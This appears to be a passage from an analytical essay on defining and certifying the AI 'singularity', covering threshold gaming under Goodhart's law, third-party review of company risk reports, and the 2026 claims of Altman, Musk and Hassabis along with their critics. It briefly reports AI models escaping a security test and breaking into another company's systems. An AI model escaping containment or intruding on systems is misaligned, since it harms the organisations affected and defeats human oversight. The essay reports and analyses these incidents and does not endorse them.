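For example, in the 2000s the government required English emergency departments to admit or discharge almost every patient within four hours. Researchers found that the number of patients leaving the departments peaked sharply in the last few minutes before the limit. Waiting times improved, but the share of patients who left within four hours no longer showed how well the departments were working.

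People would also manipulate the computing-growth measure if anything of value depended on it. A chipmaker can raise its count of calculations per second by using fewer digits in each calculation. A government that wanted to announce the singularity first could fill a warehouse with processors and never turn them on. People can also manipulate a measure to stay below a threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer could avoid that presumption by training a model a little less and letting it do more calculations each time someone uses it.

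Thresholds based on goals can be gamed in a different way. An official who must achieve six of ten equally weighted goals can do so with the least effort by choosing the six easiest and neglecting the rest, which may include one on Alzheimer's disease. Careful weights would help, but the official would then look for the goal with the most weight relative to the effort it required.

An achieved goal is harder to fake than a benchmark score if the goal is close to what people want. An official could meet the goal "hardly any child dies before the age of five" only by saving children or falsifying death records. The computing-growth definition has no equivalent safeguard, because nobody wants calculations for their own sake. The achieved-goals definition is therefore less vulnerable to Goodhart's law, provided that the goals describe people's lives directly.

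Anthropic has reasons both to report meeting its threshold and to report falling short of it. Meeting it could bring safety restrictions that slow the business down, which is a reason to report 1.97 and not 2. But by announcing in a prospectus that it has met the threshold, the company tells investors that its technology is improving extremely fast. 杨 notes both effects, but we cannot tell which is stronger, so we cannot correct the company's statement for bias.

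### Who should certify a threshold

The company is usually the obvious choice to judge whether a threshold has been met because it has the best information, but it also usually has the most to gain or lose. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was a small staff survey with loosely framed questions.

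Outside evaluators have less at stake but depend on the company for access. Anthropic could veto publication of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, or remove any part of it, but it removed nothing. For the November assessment, METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but no other payment.

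Chan and colleagues suggest giving sensitive figures to auditors or government officials in confidence. This seems the best arrangement for a threshold that depends on company secrets, provided that the index, the starting period and the method of analysis are written down before anyone sees the results. Without that rule, an honest certifier at Anthropic could have chosen any figure from 1.1 to 2.9. The expert panel that OpenAI and Microsoft planned had no such rule, and would probably have had to invent its own definition of AGI while billions of dollars depended on the answer.

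Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported on 30 November that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want AI companies to agree on such limits, with safeguards in place before each step up. Each step would require a measure of intelligence that works above the human level, where testers can no longer rely on questions they know how to answer. Every company would also have a reason to measure its own model as just below the limit and its rivals' models as just above it.

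## The claims of 2026 that the singularity has arrived

Three of the best-known people in AI said in 2026 that the singularity had arrived or was beginning. None of them defined the term, so we have to infer what each meant from the evidence he offered.

### What Hassabis, Altman and Musk said

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, made the most cautious claim. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that in May he told a company conference that humanity was standing at the "foothills of the singularity". IT之家's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：人类已经进入了“奇点”时代* (2026) reports that he also predicted a change 100 times as great as the Industrial Revolution. The word "foothills" implies that the singularity mostly lies ahead, and Hassabis seems to judge it by how much it will change the world.

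Sam Altman went further in an episode of the podcast *Relentless* released on 25 July. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said, adding that ten years earlier he and his colleagues had talked about it over lunch without being very serious. Küstür (2026), in *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi*, places the remark about 17 minutes into a 70-minute conversation on how to start a company. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) gives the reporter's own explanation of the singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself, but the remarks it quotes do not mention self-improvement.

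Altman probably did not mean that AI had overtaken people at everything, either. 龙 reports in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* that Altman called AGI "very near" on another podcast at about the same time, so he did not think it had arrived. In 2025 he had predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence in every field by 2030. His claim makes most sense as one about the speed of progress, especially since his 2025 essay describes a gradual singularity.

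This version of the claim is hard to test. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, points out that if the transformation begins while daily life still seems normal, people can treat each new AI ability as another sign of it. Perhaps only a long halt in progress would count against the claim.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, made the claim several times in 2026, for different reasons.

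- In January he was reacting to Moltbook, a social network on which AI programs post messages to each other. Fortune (2026) quotes him as calling it "just the very early stages of the singularity".
- In July, after AI models had escaped from a security test and broken into another company's systems, he wrote: "We are in the Singularity."
- At the end of July he gave a broader reason, that AI was "already superhuman at many things", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).
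- On 22 November he wrote that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", and also welcomed people to the singularity because of a new version of Tesla's driving software. The source for both posts is srmanuel (2026), in *Welcome to the Singularity*, a forum post that passes on a report from the news site The Ticker.

In his January post, Musk added that humanity was using much less than a billionth of the Sun's power. This is true, but that share would be an odd measure of the singularity. People use roughly 20 trillion watts, and the Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much. Matching the Sun's output would take 44 doublings, or about 1,500 years if energy use grew by 2 per cent a year.

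The driving software is the only evidence Musk gave that resembles a human goal, since most people want safer roads. Tesla says that drivers now have to make 25 times fewer critical interventions, but Nedelea notes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company did not publish the earlier rate. If the old software needed an intervention every 100 miles, an American who drives 13,000 miles a year would still have to intervene about five times a year. The new software would come close to driving the car by itself only if the old rate was already much lower, such as one intervention every 10,000 miles, which would now mean one in 19 years.

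Musk also changed his description of AI between July and November, from "superhuman at many things" to superintelligence, but drew the same conclusion from both. Superintelligence is a much stronger claim. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, and a system could be superhuman at a thousand things without being a superintelligence.

### What the critics denied

Gary Marcus complained that none of the people claiming we had reached the singularity had defined the term. He therefore went through several definitions in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* and rejected the claim under each.

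- Technology has not grown beyond human control, because people can still switch it off.
- People have not merged with machines, as Kurzweil expects.
- The future has not become impossible to foresee.
- No machine far surpasses every human, as Good's would. By Marcus's count, AI could do at most two of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage.
- The promised age of abundance has not come, and some employers who boasted of replacing workers with AI have quietly hired people again.

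This method is better than attacking one definition, but the list omits the meaning that best fits Altman's claim. Marcus denies that progress is out of control but does not deny that it has become faster. His count of two tasks also predates the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told Live Science that the security incidents showed incompetence. He said engineers in other industries routinely seal off their tests, and the companies had not done so properly. He accepted that the point where AI does most of the work of improving AI is "slowly arriving", but added that people have used tools to make better tools since they first shaped flint.

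He is right that such loops are old. But an intelligence explosion depends on whether each round gets shorter and whether people still have to take part. A toolmaker with a better flint still had to make the next one by hand. The history of tools therefore shows that a loop need not lead to an explosion, but we cannot infer from it whether this one will.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth of the University of Sussex sets a much higher standard. He says the singularity "has got to be good at everything and change everything", and he thinks AI is still weak at common sense and at acting in the physical world. His standard requires both human ability and results for people, so a machine that could do everything but sat unused would fail it, as would a machine with limited abilities that ended disease.

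Outside experts were divided over Altman's claim. The Jerusalem Post's *Sam Altman claims AI singularity reached, Technion expert says it is possible* describes the singularity as the moment when AI becomes better than people at generating results, and quotes an expert who thinks Altman may be right. In *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026), two South African experts agree on the test for the singularity but disagree on whether AI has passed it.

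| Who | Has it arrived? | What the singularity seems to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Its early stages | A very large change in the world |
| Altman | Yes | Fast progress that builds up gradually |
| Musk, July | Yes | AI surpasses people at many things |
| Musk, November | Yes | Superintelligence, or a large gain in safety |
| Marcus | No | Several meanings, above all AI that surpasses every expert |
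| Crowcroft | No | Mainly AI improving itself |
| Seth | No | AI good at everything, with results that change everything |
| The South African experts | One yes, one no | The same test for both |

No one listed in the table relies on the computing-growth definition. Kurzweil's threshold of 10³⁵ calculations per second is decades away by his figures for price-performance.

### Banning the word "singularity"

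In "Verbal Disputes" (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a test for whether people disagree about facts or only about a word. Both sides try to restate their disagreement without using the word. If they still disagree about a sentence for reasons other than the meaning of its words, and that disagreement was part of the original dispute, then the dispute is at least partly about facts. Otherwise, it is probably only about the word.

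William James described a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. The man passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but he is never behind it. People who agree on both facts can disagree only about whether to call this "going round" the squirrel.

Here is what happens when we do the same with the singularity.

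| Statement | People who say it has arrived | Critics | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI beats nearly everyone at some mental tasks | Agree | Agree | Nothing |
| Technology has ended disease and poverty | Do not claim this | Deny it | Nothing |
| AI repeatedly builds better AI with almost no human help | Altman and Musk do not say so in the remarks above | Deny it | Little, for now |
| AI beats the best people at practically everything | Musk seemed to say so in November | Deny it | A question of fact |
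| AI will do so by 2030 | Altman predicted it | Marcus thinks it unlikely | A question of fact |
| People could still stop AI if they chose to | Altman does not deny it | Marcus says they could | Partly a question of fact |

Altman and Seth's disagreement over whether the singularity has arrived is mostly about what the word means. Seth accepts that AI is very good at coding and proofs, and Altman does not say that it is good at everything. They would still disagree about how close AI is to being good at everything, but they could discuss that without the word "singularity".

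Commentators also disagree less about AI building AI than the headlines suggest. Axios, which reported the claims sympathetically, notes that people still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computers. Bernard Marr, a business consultant, uses the same facts to deny that the singularity has arrived. His *What Is The Singularity And Are We There Yet?* (2026) makes self-improvement without human direction the key test. Nick Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of it, but says that current AI cannot keep learning from experience, comparing it to a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) gives a similar reason for concluding that the singularity has not arrived.

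Musk's November claim can still be tested without the word "singularity". A superintelligence should be able to do all ten of the tasks Marcus set, so failure at several would be good evidence against him. But the word "intelligence" may need banning too. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at Sydney quoted in The Week, argue that people and machines can't be ranked on a single scale, since AI far exceeds us at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. If they are right, "AI is more intelligent than people" has no definite meaning until someone lists the tasks and says how much each one counts. Making that list would raise the same problems as listing human goals.

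The disagreement over control depends on what "could" means. Engineers can switch off a particular system, as OpenAI did after its models broke out, but stopping AI everywhere would require rival companies and governments to act together. Marr reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI laboratories signed a petition calling for tools that would make it possible to slow progress, which suggests that they doubt such tools exist today. Marcus himself says greed keeps people from stopping. He and the signatories may agree that AI systems can be switched off and disagree only about whether anyone can get enough people to do it.

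Banning the word would not end the dispute between the two South Africans, however, because they already share a test. Either they read the evidence differently, or they apply a vague term in the test differently, in which case we could ban that term too.

### What the claimants have to sell

A dispute over what "singularity" means can still matter if money depends on it. IT之家 reports that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when Altman spoke. Musk has a financial interest in Tesla's driving software and in the computers that other companies use for AI. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing. Crowcroft accuses Musk and the AI companies of "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat".

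These interests do not show that the claims are false, since a company that had brought about the singularity would also want investors to know. But if an executive would make the same claim whether or not it were true, the claim is almost no evidence, and we need evidence that does not depend on the executive's word. Volunteers who did not help produce the proof of the Riemann hypothesis checked it, so Anthropic's interest in the result does not weaken the proof.

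Critics have interests too. Marcus wins his bet with Brundage if AI still fails at three or more of the ten tasks at the end of 2027. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". His denial might be more credible because excitement about AI helps to sell his chips, but fear of runaway AI could also lead to laws that reduce his sales.

### Vinge's warning signs

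In 1993 Vinge described several symptoms he expected as the singularity approached. He expected hardware to stop improving early in the 2000s if the singularity were not coming.

| What Vinge expected | In 2026 | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over higher and higher levels of work | Partly true | Employers blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway |
| Radical ideas quickly become commonplace | True of the singularity itself | Famous people keep talking about it |
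| Other artists find the future as hard to imagine as science-fiction writers do | Unclear | Fashion in fiction |
| The event that sets it off surprises even the researchers | Surprises, but no runaway | Badly secured tests |
| Networked machines seem to wake up together | Moltbook looked a little like this | Programs trained on human writing imitate it |
| If it is not coming, hardware levels off | Hardware kept improving | Other obstacles could still prevent it |

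The evidence on AI's effect on work is mixed. Marr reports that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its software, which is skilled work. ABC News reports thousands of job cuts that companies attribute to AI, in industries from technology to airlines. But American employers dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month, so thousands of cuts would barely show in the national figures. Marcus cites a newspaper report that large employers were planning to add staff again, partly because of AI's costs and limitations. The "true technological unemployment" that Vinge expected, with productive work left to an ever smaller elite, had not happened.

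The spread of the idea is the clearest match with Vinge's predictions. He wrote that the singularity would loom larger over human affairs until the idea became commonplace. Altman's lunchtime joke became an international news story within ten years. But the idea would also spread if the singularity were far off and executives merely found it useful to talk about.

Vinge imagined researchers protesting that all their earlier models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been adjusting some parameters. The break-ins of 2026 surprised the companies, but the models were working on tasks people had given them. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that in a singularity AI would also set its own goals and sustain itself, and "that didn't happen at all".

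A sign is evidence of a singularity only if it is less likely to appear without one. Suppose the idea has a 90 per cent chance of becoming commonplace if the singularity is near, and a 60 per cent chance in an ordinary technology boom. Seeing it should then multiply the odds of a singularity by 90/60, or 1.5. Someone who had put the probability at 10 per cent should raise it to about 14 per cent. Several signs would be stronger evidence only if they had separate causes, and publicity for AI could produce more than one of Vinge's signs.

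Even if all the signs were present, they would show that the singularity was approaching, not that it had arrived. Vinge said much less about the arrival itself, though he did say it would probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution.

### Whether people inside it could tell

Bostrom compares the singularity to falling into a black hole. Someone who drifts across the event horizon can never return, yet "everything still seems the same as before". Physicists define the horizon by whether light leaving a place will ever escape, which depends partly on what falls in later. So an astronaut could know everything about their present surroundings and still not know which side of the horizon they were on.

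The comparison works well if the singularity means losing control permanently. Whether the loss is permanent depends on what people and machines do afterwards, so nobody can tell at the time. The comparison works less well if the singularity means creating a superintelligence, which people could test, or achieving goals such as curing cancer, which patients would notice.

Seth has a different reason for thinking that we will recognise the singularity only in hindsight. From any point on an exponential curve, he says, the future looks impossibly steep and the past looks flat, so feeling that we are at a critical point is not evidence that we are at one. Kevin Kelly raised this objection to Kurzweil, and Altman made the same observation about the curve in his 2025 essay.

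The argument is a good reply to anyone who relies on the feeling. But it also means that looking back at the curve will not show whether a singularity happened, because the growth of 2026 will look flat in 2046, just as the growth of 2006 looks flat to us. Later observers can recognize a singularity only if they know something besides the curve, such as how people's lives changed. Seth's own requirement that the singularity "change everything" is about such changes.

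The achieved-goals definition provides this kind of evidence, although some of it comes late. In the earlier example, technology must achieve six of ten equal goals within twenty years. The table gives invented dates for seven of the ten.

| Goal | Achieved | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a famous conjecture | 2030 | 2030 |
| End extreme poverty | 2032 | 2034 |
| Make child deaths rare everywhere | 2033 | 2035 |
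| Eradicate malaria | 2035 | 2038 |
| Cure most cancers permanently | 2036 | 2046 |
| Restore sight to most blind people | 2037 | 2039 |
| Give everyone clean water | 2039 | 2041 |

The sixth success comes in 2037, so that is the date of the singularity. Nobody can show this at the time, because doctors need until 2046 to be sure that the cancers will not return. By 2041, people have confirmed that six goals other than the cancer one have been met, so they know that the singularity has happened and date it to 2039. They move the date back to 2037 when the cancer results arrive.

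Seth is right that people would have to wait, but here they would wait four years and could follow the count as it rose. They would also know in advance what they were waiting for, unlike anyone watching an exponential curve.

People can rule out a singularity of this kind much sooner than they can confirm one. In 2026 more than a million people still die of tuberculosis each year, and no treatment has ended Alzheimer's disease. If the list of goals gives enough weight to health and counts a goal only when people's lives have changed, we can already say that technology has not fulfilled the list. We can be less sure if a goal counts once technology is able to achieve it, because a drug now in trials could turn out to be a cure.
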